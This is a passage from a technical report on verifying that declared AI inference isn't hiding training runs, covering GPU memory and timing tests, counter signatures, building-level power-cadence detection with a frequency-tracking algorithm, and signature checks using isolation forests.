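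A later survey, *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025), describes the attack as hard to exploit because the signal is coarse. The clock takes milliseconds to respond, and a 3 GHz processor completes three million cycles in one millisecond, so each change reflects an average over many operations. This is a serious obstacle to recovering a key, but it matters much less to a verifier, who wants to know the average load over seconds.

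### How much memory the work occupies

Training needs more memory than inference because it must store more than the weights. The table shows what a GPU stores for each weight in standard mixed-precision training, which does most of its arithmetic on 16-bit numbers. The table assumes the Adam optimizer, which is very common and keeps two running averages for every weight.

| Stored for each weight | Inference (bytes) | Training (bytes) |
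|---|---|---|
| Weight, 16-bit | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient, 16-bit | – | 2 |
| Precise copy of the weight, 32-bit | – | 4 |
| Running average of the gradient, 32-bit | – | 4 |
| Running average of the squared gradient, 32-bit | – | 4 |
| Total per weight | 2 | 16 |
| Total for 8 billion weights | 16 GB | 128 GB |

Training needs the precise copy of the weights because each update is tiny. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, rounding would erase a change of less than about 0.2% of a weight. Training also must keep intermediate results from the forward pass until the backward pass has used them, which can add tens of gigabytes of memory.

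Memory readings often don't show this eightfold difference, so they are an unreliable way to recognise training. NVML reports the memory that programs have reserved, whether or not they are using it. Serving programs such as vLLM reserve most of a GPU's memory when they start, about nine tenths by default. On an H200 with 141 GB, that is 127 GB, almost exactly what training the eight-billion-weight model needs.

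Serving programs reserve this much memory because inference can use it. A language model stores data about every earlier token of a conversation, and a typical model with eight billion weights needs about 130 kilobytes per token, so a conversation of 8,000 tokens takes up about 1 GB. The model and the stored data for a hundred such conversations occupy about 120 GB.

Training can also use less memory per GPU than the table suggests. Large runs usually split the weights, gradients and running averages among many GPUs. With eight GPUs, each holds 16 GB of the 128 GB, as much as a single GPU holds for inference. Low-rank adaptation needs little more than the 16 GB of existing weights, because it computes gradients and running averages only for the small set of weights it adds.

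A low reading is therefore better evidence than a high one. A GPU working alone with only 20 GB reserved can't be training all the weights of this model in the standard way, but one with 130 GB reserved might be training or serving.

Changes in memory use over time help a little more. The classifier in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* uses the amount of memory in use, its growth during the first 30 seconds and the time until it levels off. Memory use levels off almost immediately in a serving program that reserves everything at the start, but it may keep growing through the first few steps of a training program.

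### How much data it moves

Decode should stand out in NVML's memory utilisation reading. For the layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights discussed earlier, an H200 processing 4,096 tokens at once needs 139 microseconds for the arithmetic and 21 microseconds to move the data. At full speed, the memory would be busy about 15% of the time, compared with practically all the time in decode for one user.

The same calculation applies to the forward and backward passes of training, so this reading doesn't distinguish training from prefill either. The optimizer update keeps the memory fully busy, but too briefly to show up in readings taken once a second.

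The volume of PCIe traffic between a GPU and its host computer depends on the type of data the model processes. A language model training on 8,000 tokens a second, each stored as a four-byte number, receives a negligible 32 kilobytes a second. An image classifier that processes 2,500 small colour images a second receives about 375 megabytes a second. Inference for either model takes similar inputs and produces small outputs, so ordinary PCIe traffic is a poor guide to whether a GPU is training.

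Saving progress is more distinctive. A long training run regularly copies its state to storage so that it can resume after a failure. For eight billion weights, the precise copies and running averages total 96 GB, which takes about four seconds to send to the host at 25 GB a second. Inference never needs to export its weights, but some inference services also cause large transfers by moving stored conversations to the host's memory and back. NVML measures the PCIe rate over only 20 milliseconds at a time, so polling once a second covers 2% of the traffic. That is enough to notice a four-second transfer but not most short ones.

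The largest difference may be in the traffic between GPUs. Suppose eight GPUs each hold a full copy of the 16-bit weights and train on different parts of a batch. After every backward pass, they have to average their gradients, which come to 16 GB per GPU. With the usual method, each GPU sends about 28 GB per step, which takes about 60 milliseconds at the 450 GB a second that an H200 can send over NVLink.

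Inference might not cause any such traffic, because a model of this size fits on one GPU. If a service splits the model among eight GPUs, they exchange intermediate results twice per layer, or 64 times per pass, and each GPU sends a little under 1 MB per token. During prefill this can add up to many gigabytes a second, but in small, frequent exchanges instead of one large burst per step.

These figures are calculations for idealised cases, and confirming that the contrast holds in practice would require testing a classifier on recorded NVLink traffic. Rahman and Tajdari do not include NVLink throughput in their nine readings, but they name it and matrix-unit activity as extra signals for a fuller monitor. Detailed traffic recordings would also be more intrusive, since attackers have used data from a GPU's memory bus to work out neural networks' designs.

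### Timing a task the verifier chose

In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) ask what a verifier can learn if the operator may have tampered with both the GPU and the computer that controls it. The verifier can't trust readings from either, so it sends the GPU a task, checks the answer and measures how long it took. Each task contains fresh random numbers, so the operator can't prepare the answer in advance. Monfared and colleagues tried four tasks, which stress different parts of the GPU.

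In a guessing puzzle, the GPU has to find a number whose hash falls below a target. A hash is a scrambled value that nobody can predict without computing it, so the GPU has to try numbers until one works. If one guess in 8,000 succeeds, the GPU needs 8,000 guesses on average, while the verifier can check the answer with a single calculation. Computing the hash also takes a lot of memory, which makes it harder to do quickly on other kinds of chip.

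On an NVIDIA T4, a small data-centre GPU, the puzzle took moderately longer when the GPU was also running a language model that used 2 GB, and longer still with one that used 9 GB. But solving times vary widely by chance, following an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. The average of 300 solutions still has a standard error of about 6%, so the verifier has to collect many answers to detect a modest slowdown.

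In the repeated-squaring test, the GPU squares a number, keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed large number, and repeats this about a million times. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra cores can't speed up a single chain. Monfared and colleagues ran many chains side by side to occupy the GPU. The times varied much less than for the guessing puzzle and grew almost in proportion to the number of steps. The test runs on the general-purpose cores, so it is most sensitive to other work that uses them.

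**Matrix multiplication.** This task uses the GPU's specialised matrix units because AI models do most of their arithmetic on them. An H100 multiplies random matrices with 32,768 rows and columns until a result meets a target, much as in the guessing puzzle. Each multiplication requires 7 × 10¹³ operations, which take at least 71 milliseconds at the peak 16-bit rate.

The verifier can check the multiplication without repeating it. To test whether AB = C, it picks a random vector v and compares A(Bv) with Cv, which takes only three matrix-vector multiplications. A wrong answer passes one such check at most half the time, so it passes all five checks in this test with a probability of at most 1 in 32. Together, the five checks need about 2,000 times fewer operations than the multiplication. In the experiments, larger language models on the same GPU slowed the task more.

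In a memory check, the verifier fills part of the GPU's memory with incompressible random data. At unpredictable moments, up to two minutes apart, it asks for a hash that depends on many scattered parts of the data. If the operator has moved the data to the host's memory to make room for something else, the GPU has to fetch it over PCIe, which is much slower.

With 60 GB of data on an H100, the difference exceeded 350 milliseconds in a test of 550 measurements, far more than the usual variation in network delay, so the verifier could be in another building. Moving the 60 GB back over PCIe takes about a second, so there isn't time to do it after the question arrives. When Monfared and colleagues ran a language model with 72 billion weights, the model and the data no longer fitted in memory together, and the answers became visibly slower.

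The memory check is the easiest to connect to a rule about training. It leaves 20 GB of an 80 GB H100 for other work, which is enough to run an eight-billion-weight model for a few users but not to train all its weights on that GPU alone. As explained earlier, a training run spread over many GPUs could still fit.

The memory check is also the least disruptive of the four tasks. Over ten minutes, it had almost no effect on power use or the language model's speed. The other three tasks ran continuously, which noticeably increased power use or slowed the model. The memory check's drawback is that it occupies memory a commercial service would otherwise use for its customers.

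### What a slow answer means

A slow answer shows that the GPU did not have the expected capacity or memory free at that moment. It may have been doing other work, or the operator may have passed the task to a slower chip. A slow answer doesn't show whether the other work was training. These experiments used inference as the competing work, so they show only that the tests respond to load.

Ordinary changes in clock speed can also slow an answer. A GPU running at 1,275 MHz takes about 11% longer to compute a chain of squarings than one at 1,410 MHz, even if it is doing nothing else. Heat or a power cap could therefore produce the same slowdown as a small hidden job. Clock speed has less effect on the 350-millisecond gap in the memory check, because that gap comes mainly from the slower connection.

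Monfared and colleagues do not give detection or false-alarm rates, and they leave choosing thresholds for each GPU model to future work. In the memory check, the histograms of fast and slow answers are clearly separated, but a verifier would need to know how often they overlap under all the conditions of a real data centre.

Kimpson and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the tests run on the operator's own untrusted hardware. The verifier receives a correct answer within a certain time but can't see which chip produced it. Monfared and colleagues partly address this with rounding errors, which differ slightly between GPU models. They mix these errors into the stored data, so a different GPU model would give a wrong or late answer. They accept that an identical GPU would still pass.

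That is a large gap for a verifier, because an operator with a thousand declared GPUs and a few undeclared ones of the same model could use the undeclared ones to answer the timing tests. A fast answer shows that some GPU of the right model had free capacity. To conclude that a particular GPU was free, the verifier would also need a reliable count of the chips or control over the cables leading to them.

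### Comparing known routines with a reference

Timing tests reveal little about what else a GPU is running. *ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) instead checks whether each known, trusted GPU routine still behaves as it did in a reference recording. It is meant to protect users from attackers who interfere with programs on a shared GPU.

The recordings come from the GPU's performance counters, which track events such as instructions executed and data read from memory. A whole program's recording varies too much from run to run to serve as a reference, so ShadowScope divides it into single routines. It inserts a short marker before and after each routine, using an instruction that ordinary programs rarely need, so it shows up clearly in one of the counters. It then compares each routine's recording with the reference, accepts a correlation above 0.8, and raises an alarm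 after four mismatches in a row.

For each test program, Almusaddar and colleagues collected 100 reference recordings, 100 normal ones and 100 made during an attack. They report the following averages.

| Attack | GPU | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirecting a routine to the attacker's code | V100 | 96% | 9% |
| Skipping layers of a neural network | V100 | 95% | 2% |
| Repeated memory access intended to flip stored bits | RTX 4060 | 100% | 4% |
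| Blocking memory to slow other programs | RTX 4060 | 100% | 4% |

Detection worked worst on short routines. For a sorting program in the first test, the detection rate fell to 87% and the false-alarm rate rose to 25%, because the counters produced fewer than 20 readings for some routines. Other programs on the same GPU also disturb the recordings. The average similarity between recordings of one neural network fell from 0.98 to 0.90 when a simple addition program ran beside it.

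Almusaddar and colleagues simulated a second version, ShadowScope+, which would build the counters and the comparison into the chip. On a model of a much older and smaller GPU, its slowdown averaged 4.6% and ranged from 0.4% to 9.2%. They give no comparable figure for the software version, which produced the rates in the table and relies on NVIDIA's profiling tools.

ShadowScope also assumes that nobody can tamper with the counters, so a verifier could use the method on an operator's declared routines only if the counters were protected and the operator's own software contained markers.

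## Finding a training run in a building's power meter

A probe on every GPU's power cable gives a verifier detailed recordings, but a large data centre would need tens of thousands of probes. A single meter where the electricity enters the building is much easier to install and guard. It records only the building's total power draw, so the short dips and layer rhythms of individual GPUs mostly disappear. But large training runs also have a rhythm that thousands of GPUs share, and this remains visible in the total.

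### Why training has a beat

In a large training run, each GPU works on its own part of the batch, and then all of them must combine their gradients before the next step begins. The fastest GPUs wait for the slowest. The cluster therefore alternates between a computing phase, when power is close to the GPUs' rated limit, and a communication phase, when the arithmetic units are mostly idle and power falls. The rate at which this cycle repeats is called the iteration cadence.

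The length of each cycle depends largely on how much arithmetic a training step requires. Suppose a model with 70 billion weights trains on batches of four million tokens. At six operations per weight per token, each step takes about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations. If 4,000 GPUs each sustain 400 trillion operations per second, the arithmetic takes slightly more than a second, and communication adds to that. More GPUs would shorten the cycle, and a bigger model or batch would lengthen it.

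Choukse, Warrier and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA published a recording of this cycle from a production training job on racks of H100s (*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, 2025). They found most of the variation in power at frequencies between 0.2 and 3 Hz. According to *EasyRider* (2026), a proposal for smoothing such swings, a large cluster's power draw may fall by 80 to 95% within a fraction of a second at the end of a step.

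The swings remain large across the whole building because the GPUs' power rises and falls together. If 10,000 GPUs vary in step by 200 W around their average, the total varies by 2 MW. If they vary independently, most of the rises and falls cancel, and the total typically varies by only 200 W × √10,000, or 20 kW.

Smaller-scale measurements fit this pattern. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model with 70 billion weights on two to sixteen computers, each with four H100s, and recorded their power ten times a second. The standard deviation of the total power grew in proportion to the number of computers, so going from two to sixteen would multiply it by eight. If each computer's power varied independently, it would grow by a factor of only 2.8. But the standard deviation covers the whole session, so it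 also includes slower changes that all the computers share, such as the few minutes of loading at the start.

Inference usually has no such beat. A serving program adds new requests and removes finished ones after every decode step, so the work changes constantly. Servers handling different users also don't need to synchronize with one another.

Inference can sometimes produce a regular power cycle like that of training. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) recorded 405 inference runs and 1,788 fine-tuning runs at ten readings a second. In some of the inference runs, a test program kept a fixed number of requests active at all times. These requests started together and finished at about the same time, and the next group then did the same, so power rose and fell with a period close to the time one request takes. At 10 milliseconds per token, the cycle would repeat every 1.3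 seconds for answers of 128 tokens, which is well within the range of training, and every 20 seconds for answers of 2,048 tokens. Requests from real users arrive irregularly and vary in length, which should blur the pattern, but a company processing a large batch of similar documents might well produce it.

### Why grid operators already care

Electricity grids have natural frequencies at which a small, regular push can build up a large oscillation. Choukse and colleagues list three ranges. Below about 1 Hz, distant parts of a grid can swing against each other through long transmission lines. Between 1 and 2.5 Hz, neighbouring power plants can swing against each other, and from about 7 Hz upwards, turbine shafts can twist back and forth until the metal fatigues. Many training runs iterate at frequencies in the lower two ranges.

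In 2019, a faulty power plant in Florida caused a 200 MW oscillation at 0.25 Hz. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) reports that the oscillation reached New England with an amplitude of 50 MW and lasted 18 minutes. The paper calculates that the power draw of a cluster of 100,000 H100s would swing by 66.7 MW during training, or 600 W per GPU plus power supply losses.

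Sudden jumps in demand are also a problem. NVIDIA notes that power plants may need between one and 90 minutes to respond to them. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) reports that a reliability official in Texas compared the load of AI data centres to that of steel mills, with "very fast, very large ramps".

Some utilities have begun to limit how much a facility's power can oscillate. Southern Company, which supplies much of the south-eastern United States, allows swings of at most 10 MW at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 Hz, and 2.5 MW between 5 and 55 Hz. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) adds that the limit applies separately to each 0.1 Hz band. To enforce such limits, utilities have to measure the same oscillations that a verifier would look for.

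### Following a beat that drifts

Kimpson, Baker and Graham, who also measured the A100's energy per operation, designed a detector for this rhythm in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). They assume that an operator has declared its workload to be inference and that the verifier owns a tamper-evident meter on the building's supply. The detector is meant to determine from five minutes of readings whether the main job in the building is training.

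A perfectly regular beat would appear as a sharp line at one frequency in the spectrum of those readings. But the beat of a real run changes over time, because one overheating GPU or congested network link can slow the whole cluster by tens of percent for anything from less than a minute to several hours. These changes smear the line across many frequencies in a long recording, so it may no longer stand out. The detector therefore looks for a line in short pieces of the recording and follows it from one piece to the next. Kimpson and colleagues took the method from passive sonar and searches for gravitational waves, where the signal is also a faint tone with an unsteady pitch.

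It works in four steps:

1. Cut the recording into frames of 16 seconds, each overlapping the next by half. Five minutes gives 36 frames.
2. Calculate the spectrum of each frame. Because a frame lasts 16 seconds, the frequencies are 1/16 Hz, or 0.0625 Hz, apart. The detector uses the 23 of them that lie between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz.
3. Divide the power at each frequency by the median of the 23 values in the same frame, and take the natural logarithm. The result, L, is zero for a frequency of typical strength and 3.0 for one about twenty times as strong.
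4. Find the path through the frames, with one frequency per frame, that collects the highest total of L without jumping around too much.

Dividing by the median keeps a general rise in power from looking like a line. A real line stays visible because one or two strong values among 23 barely change the median.

The score of the best path is

V = (1/n) × max [ Σ L(k_j, j) − λ Σ |k_j − k_(j−1)| ]

Here n is the number of frames, k_j is the position of the path in frame j, counted in frequency steps, and the maximum is over all possible paths. The first sum adds up the strength of the signal along the path. The second subtracts a penalty for every change of frequency. Kimpson and colleagues set λ to 1, so moving by one frequency step lowers L by 1. Such a move raises L only if it reaches a signal at least 2.7 times as strong, or leads to stronger signals later.

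An invented example with three frames and three frequencies shows how this works. The values of L are:

| Frequency | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8750 Hz | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.9375 Hz | 0.4 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| 1.0000 Hz | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.9 |

The detector moves through the frames from left to right and keeps, for each frequency, only the best score of any path that ends there. In frame 1, these scores are simply the values of L. A path can reach 0.9375 Hz in frame 2 from three places:

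- from 0.8750 Hz, with a score of 3.0 − 1 = 2.0;
- from 0.9375 Hz, with a score of 0.4;
- from 1.0000 Hz, with a score of 0.1 − 1 = −0.9.

The best of these is 2.0, and adding the value 2.6 gives 4.6. The same calculation fills in the rest of the table, where the brackets give the frequency the best path came from.

| Frequency | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8750 Hz | 3.0 | 3.5 (0.8750) | 3.8 (0.9375) |
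| 0.9375 Hz | 0.4 | 4.6 (0.8750) | 7.0 (0.9375) |
| 1.0000 Hz | 0.1 | 1.3 (0.8750) | 6.5 (0.9375) |

The highest final score is 7.0. Tracing the brackets backwards shows that its path starts at 0.8750 Hz, moves to 0.9375 Hz and stays there, so V is 7.0/3, or about 2.3. A path through the strongest value in every frame would end at 1.0000 Hz and total 8.5, but the penalty of 2 for its two moves would reduce its score to 6.5. A path that never moved could score at most 5.4. With the penalty, the best path can still follow a gradual drift but is less likely to jump to every random peak.

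This method, called dynamic programming, always finds the best path. With 23 frequencies and 36 frames, there are about 10⁴⁹ possible paths, too many to check one by one. Dynamic programming needs fewer than 20,000 comparisons because each frequency in a frame has only 23 possible predecessors.

The detector always returns some path, even when there is no training, so the verifier needs a threshold for V. Kimpson and colleagues set it at about 0.91, which 1% of their recordings without training exceeded. In one inference recording, the best path connected random peaks and scored 0.73.

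### How well it works in simulation

Companies rarely publish power recordings of whole facilities, so Kimpson and colleagues generated theirs with a computer model. The training part of the model comes from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025), where it was built to study grid stability. Each simulated run alternates between computing and communication, with a base frequency between 0.5 and 1.5 Hz. The computing phase takes up 55 to 80% of each cycle, and power drops by about 30% in the communication phase. Ko and Zhu based these values on published measurements of GPUs and data centres, including reports that link AI facilities to grid oscillations near 1 Hz.

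In the simulated building, one large job accounted for 90% of the AI workload's peak power, and eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. The large job was either training or inference. The detector therefore had to find the main training run's line among several weaker ones from the smaller jobs, which were present even when the large job was inference.

When the operator disguised nothing, the tracker detected at least 96% of the training runs in five-minute recordings, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. It detected every run when the standard deviation of the cadence was 0.4 Hz or less, and 96% when that deviation was 1.5 Hz. A matched filter, which looks for the highest peak in a single averaged spectrum, detected 98% of runs with a steady cadence but only 59% with a drift of 0.1 Hz and 23% with a drift of 0.4 Hz.

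A drift of 0.4 Hz is large for a run with a cadence near 1 Hz, so the 23% probably describes an unusually unsteady run. But the matched filter already does poorly at a drift of 0.1 Hz, the kind of slowdown that faulty hardware causes in practice. The tracker's ability to follow the line therefore matters even when the operator isn't trying to hide the run.

The 1% false-alarm rate is uncertain because each test used only 200 training-free recordings, two of which triggered false alarms. The true rate could easily be anywhere between about 0.3% and 3.6%. Even a rate of exactly 1% would produce about three false alarms a day in a building without a large training run, because a day contains 288 five-minute windows.

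Kimpson and colleagues combine the scores of successive windows to judge whether training took place during a day. They compare each window's score with 5,000 scores from training-free recordings and calculate p, the share of scores at least as high (counting the window itself). They convert p to a number e = 1/(2√p), multiply the e values from successive windows, and raise an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. A window that scores higher than all 5,000 has an e of about 35, so two such windows give a product of about 1,250. A window with an ordinary score has an e below 1, which reduces the product.

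In a building without a large training run, e averages about 1 per window. If the windows are independent, the product has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever exceeding 1,000, however long the verifier watches. An alarm went off on 3 of 2,000 simulated days without training, which is consistent with that limit. A real building might produce more false alarms, because a machine with a steady rhythm near 1 Hz would raise the score in every window.

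When operators disguised their training, the method still detected at least 87% of runs over a day. In small-scale tests, the disguise required 93 to 267% more compute to reach the same loss.

All the detection rates depend on how well the simulation resembles a real facility. Kimpson and colleagues designed their own model of inference and have not compared it with measurements. They deliberately made inference noisy by treating it as a single large server. In a real building, the fluctuations of many independent servers would partly cancel, so detection might be easier. The 30% drop in power may also be conservative, since *EasyRider* describes much deeper drops.

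The detector's assumed cadence is more of a concern. Choukse and colleagues report that power drops recur at intervals ranging from a second or less to a few tens of seconds, depending on job size. For instance, training a model with 400 billion weights on batches of 16 million tokens takes about 3.8 × 10¹⁹ operations per step. On 16,000 GPUs that each sustain 400 trillion operations per second, a step takes six seconds, so the cadence is 0.17 Hz, well below the detector's search range. The cycle also has weaker components at multiples of 0.17 Hz, some of which fall within that range, but Kimpson and colleagues did not test whether these would be enough for detection.

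A verifier could extend the search to lower frequencies by using longer frames. At 0.3 Hz, a 16-second frame contains about five cycles. To contain five cycles of a 30-second step, a frame must last 150 seconds, and 36 half-overlapping frames of that length cover about 46 minutes. A large training run lasts for weeks, so the delay would hardly matter. The larger unknown is how steady a real building's power is over such periods, when cooling and changing user demand also affect it.

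### What the meter has to do

A meter can miss the beat if it takes readings too rarely or averages them over too long a time. It can only represent frequencies up to half its sampling rate, called the Nyquist limit, so it needs 3.4 readings a second to cover everything up to 1.7 Hz.

In the simulations, detection stayed close to 100% with two readings a second, because the simulated meter had no filter to remove frequencies above the 1 Hz limit. Aliasing moves a 1.3 Hz beat, for example, to 2 − 1.3 = 0.7 Hz. The tracker can still detect it, because it only needs to find a line somewhere in the searched range. A meter with a sharp filter would remove the 1.3 Hz beat, so it would need the full 3.4 readings a second.

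At one reading a second, the highest frequency the readings can represent is 0.5 Hz, so the detector can search only between 0.3 and 0.5 Hz. Only beats between 0.5 and 0.7 Hz or between 1.3 and 1.5 Hz, 40% of the simulated range, would appear in that band. The detection rate dropped to 33%.

Averaging weakens the beat because high and low power within the same reading cancel. If each reading is an average over τ seconds, a swing of frequency f shrinks to the fraction

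|sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|

of its true size. The fraction is zero when τ contains exactly one full cycle, that is, when f = 1/τ. To keep this zero above the searched range, 1/τ must be greater than 1.7 Hz, so τ must be shorter than about 0.6 seconds. The table gives the fraction that remains for two averaging times.

| Cadence | Averaged over 0.5 s | Averaged over 1 s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 Hz | 90% | 64% |
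| 1.0 Hz | 64% | 0% |
| 1.5 Hz | 30% | 21% |

With 20 readings a second, the tracker still detected 94% of runs when each reading was averaged over half a second, but only 32% when each was averaged over one second. Averaging weakens both the beat and the random fluctuations at the same frequency, but it weakens slower fluctuations less, so a line near 1 Hz no longer stands out from the rest of its frame. Kimpson and colleagues conclude that a meter should take at least two readings a second and average over no more than half a second.

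Many existing monitoring systems record power too slowly for this. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150 MW data centre at Meta with about 83,000 GB200 GPUs. Its rack power supplies report one-second averages, which the monitoring system records only every few seconds. A verifier would therefore have to install a separate meter, though a simple one would do. At 20 two-byte readings a second, it would produce about 3.5 megabytes a day for the whole building, whereas even the slowest recordings of electrical current discussed earlier produced 6.6 gigabytes a day for a single GPU.

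### Other things that repeat once a second

The tracker detects a persistent rhythm, which loads other than training can also produce. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five non-training loads with a similar cycle, including a non-AI program that repeats the same calculation, inference requests that arrive in regular waves, and a power controller that repeatedly overshoots and corrects itself. They then tried three classifiers. Two combined several measurements of each recording, including the tracker's score, and the third used the shape of the power signal. Each classifier labelled all five loads as training in at least 97% of recordings.

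These loads copied the shape of a training cycle, which partly explains the result. The result therefore doesn't show how often a real building would produce that shape by accident. A better classifier still wouldn't solve the problem, because no detector can separate activities that leave the same trace.

Some of these loads could plausibly occur in practice. A group of servers that handles only prefill, or one that works through a large batch of documents, may repeat the same operations in step. Many scientific simulations also alternate between calculating and exchanging data. Kimpson and colleagues also found that the power draw of a single A100 with a varying load had a component at 0.31 to 0.45 Hz, which came from the card's power management. This should matter less in a large building, because the controllers of different cards are not synchronised. With 10,000 cards, the controllers'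 combined signal would grow about 100-fold, while the signal from synchronised training would grow 10,000-fold.

A verifier could reduce false alarms by recording each building's power draw during a period known to be free of training and listing its regular rhythms. Gravitational-wave observatories keep similar lists of the tones their own equipment produces. The list would not include the rhythm of a prefill service that starts up later, so the verifier would need other evidence for it, such as current recordings from a few individual GPUs.

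The detector is also of limited use where some training is legal. If a facility is allowed to fine-tune models or train below a certain size, a line in the spectrum doesn't show whether the run that produced it is permitted. Determining that would require an estimate of how much computation took place, and power measurements can only give a rough one.

### When smoothing hides the beat

Grid operators want data centres to eliminate the power swings that the detector relies on. A data centre operator who complies may hide the evidence of training without meaning to.

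The GPUs can do some of the smoothing themselves. On the GB200, operators can limit how fast power rises and falls, set a minimum power level during operation, and keep a GPU at that level for a while after its work stops. In a simulation by Choukse and colleagues, a minimum of 90% of rated power raised the energy use of their recorded training job by 10.5%. The GB200 currently allows no minimum above 90%, and brief peaks can still reach 110%, so part of the job's periodic power swing may remain.

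At Meta, Ardestani and colleagues instead run a small program on every GPU that does meaningless calculations whenever the training job leaves the arithmetic units idle. The program can draw almost 800 W per GPU and slows training by less than 3%. They report that it completely removed the training pulses from the power of a region-wide cluster. If they checked this with their routine one-second averages, they could have missed a weak pulse near 1 Hz, but a verifier can't count on one being there.

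Batteries or capacitors can smooth power without wasting as much energy. They charge during the communication phase and discharge during the computing phase, so the building draws nearly constant power from the grid. Choukse and colleagues favour placing them in the racks and combining them with smoothing on the GPUs.

Partial smoothing may leave enough of the beat to detect. When Kimpson and colleagues simulated power equipment that removed half of the swing around the cadence, the detection rate fell by at most two percentage points. When the equipment removed 90% or more near the middle of the range, the rate fell to between 45% and 63%. Southern Company's limit would still allow a 10 MW oscillation, about 7% of a 150 MW site's power and far more than a good meter's error. Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate storage large enough to flatten the load completely, which they acknowledge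 would erase the signal at the building's meter.

If the operator smooths the power with batteries, the verifier can move the meter to the cable between the batteries and the GPUs, where the training run's beat is still present. It can also measure the batteries themselves, because they have to charge and discharge at the same beat. If the batteries are in the racks, this takes many more meters and loses much of the convenience of having only one. Moving the meter doesn't help when the smoothing happens on the GPU, because the power is already steady at the chip's own cable. An agreement that relies on power meters might therefore have to specify how operators may smooth their power, for instance by requiring batteries with a meter on the GPU side.

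## Checking a chip against recordings of its declared work

Most of the detectors described so far learn from examples what training looks like. They may miss training that resembles none of their examples, and they may flag permitted work that looks like training, as one published classifier did with all of Kimpson's prefill. A verifier who has the operator's declaration can instead try to check whether the chip is doing the declared work, which is a narrower question than whether it is training.

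### A narrower question

Scher and Thiergart proposed giving inspectors access to the operator's code for a limited time. During that time, the inspectors verify which workload is running, for example a certain version of the language model Llama 3 on 128 H100s, and record the chips' power draw, memory traffic or other activity as it runs. This recording is the workload's signature. After the inspectors lose access to the code, they continue to measure the chips and compare the new measurements with the signature. Kimpson calls this a signature check.

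The check needs no examples of forbidden work because it flags any departure from the recordings, whether the cause is training, cryptocurrency mining or something nobody has thought of. Hidden work is also harder to disguise, because it has to look like one of the declared workloads, whereas it can get past a training classifier just by looking unlike training. Because the recordings come from the operator's own chips and software, the verifier doesn't have to rely on a detector built on other machines, which might not work on these.

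The main drawback is that inspectors need access to code. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors might have to live on site for a time with restricted communication to their home country. If AI development is moving quickly, the secrets they have seen could be obsolete within months or a couple of years. Scher and Thiergart also expect a signature to depend very little on the data. A model should produce much the same signature whether it is answering questions about sport or cybersecurity, so inspectors could record it with harmless inputs and never see the sensitive ones. Each new type of workload needs a new recording and new access to code, but Scher and Thiergart think this is manageable because a few popular models will probably account for a large share of the work.

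Baker and colleagues describe a variant in which the verifier records the signatures by running the declared workloads on similar chips of its own, in a physically secured cluster, or the operator calculates what the signatures should look like. Either way, the verifier doesn't have to trust a recording made on the operator's premises. It then adds up the hours in which the signature of each of the operator's chips matched a declared workload and checks whether they account for nearly all the hours those chips were active. However, a signature from one set of chips may not fit another, and Baker and colleagues warn that a hardware backdoor could undermine the comparison.

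Kimpson found no earlier experiment that tested a signature check with sensors outside the chip, and ran one. It used the same H200 NVL, current probe and small language model as the retest of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier. The recordings cover 62 runs and 23.4 hours. The declared work was decode, prefill and idling. The other runs were either training, some of it disguised, or non-AI programs. The detector again used five-second windows and features adapted from Gargiulo and Kulp's.

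### How an isolation forest scores a window

The check must measure how unusual a new window is compared with the declared work. Kimpson used an isolation forest, which Liu, Ting and Zhou (2008) introduced in *Isolation Forest*. An isolation forest measures how quickly random cuts separate an item from the rest, whereas most earlier methods built a profile of normal data and looked for items that did not fit it.

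The algorithm builds each tree in the forest from a set of examples. It picks a feature at random, picks a random value between that feature's lowest and highest values in the set, and splits the examples at that value. It repeats this on each group until every example is alone or the tree reaches a depth limit. Unusual examples tend to be alone after very few splits.

In this invented example, the verifier has five windows of declared work with two features each:

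| Window | Power below 2 kHz | Time spent quiet |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 5% |
| B | 82% | 6% |
| C | 84% | 4% |
| D | 86% | 7% |
| E | 95% | 15% |

Of two new windows, P has 83% of its power below 2 kHz and is quiet 5.5% of the time, and Q has 97% of its power below 2 kHz and is quiet 18% of the time. One tree might first cut quiet time at 10%, which separates E from A, B, C and D. Q falls on E's side, so its path ends after one cut. P falls on the other side. A second cut, at 83.5% of power below 2 kHz, leaves P with A and B, and a third, at 81%, leaves it with only B, so P's path has three cuts.

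Other trees make different cuts, so the forest averages the path lengths over many of them. Without a depth limit, the long-run average is 3.3 cuts for P and 1.4 for Q. The forest converts this average, h, into a score:

score = 2^(−h/c)

The constant c is a typical path length for a tree with a given number of examples. For five examples, c is 2.57. P's score is 2^(−3.3/2.57), or 0.41, and Q's is 2^(−1.4/2.57), or 0.69. A higher score means a more unusual window.

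Kimpson fitted a forest of 500 trees to 680 windows of declared work, of which half were decode, a quarter prefill and a quarter idling. None of the windows recorded a training workload.

A high score shows that a window is at or beyond the edge of the declared work, but not how far beyond it or in which direction. A window with 99% of its power below 2 kHz and 60% quiet time would be much stranger than Q, but it would follow the same path as Q through every tree, because no cut can fall beyond E, the most extreme example.

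### From scores to alarms

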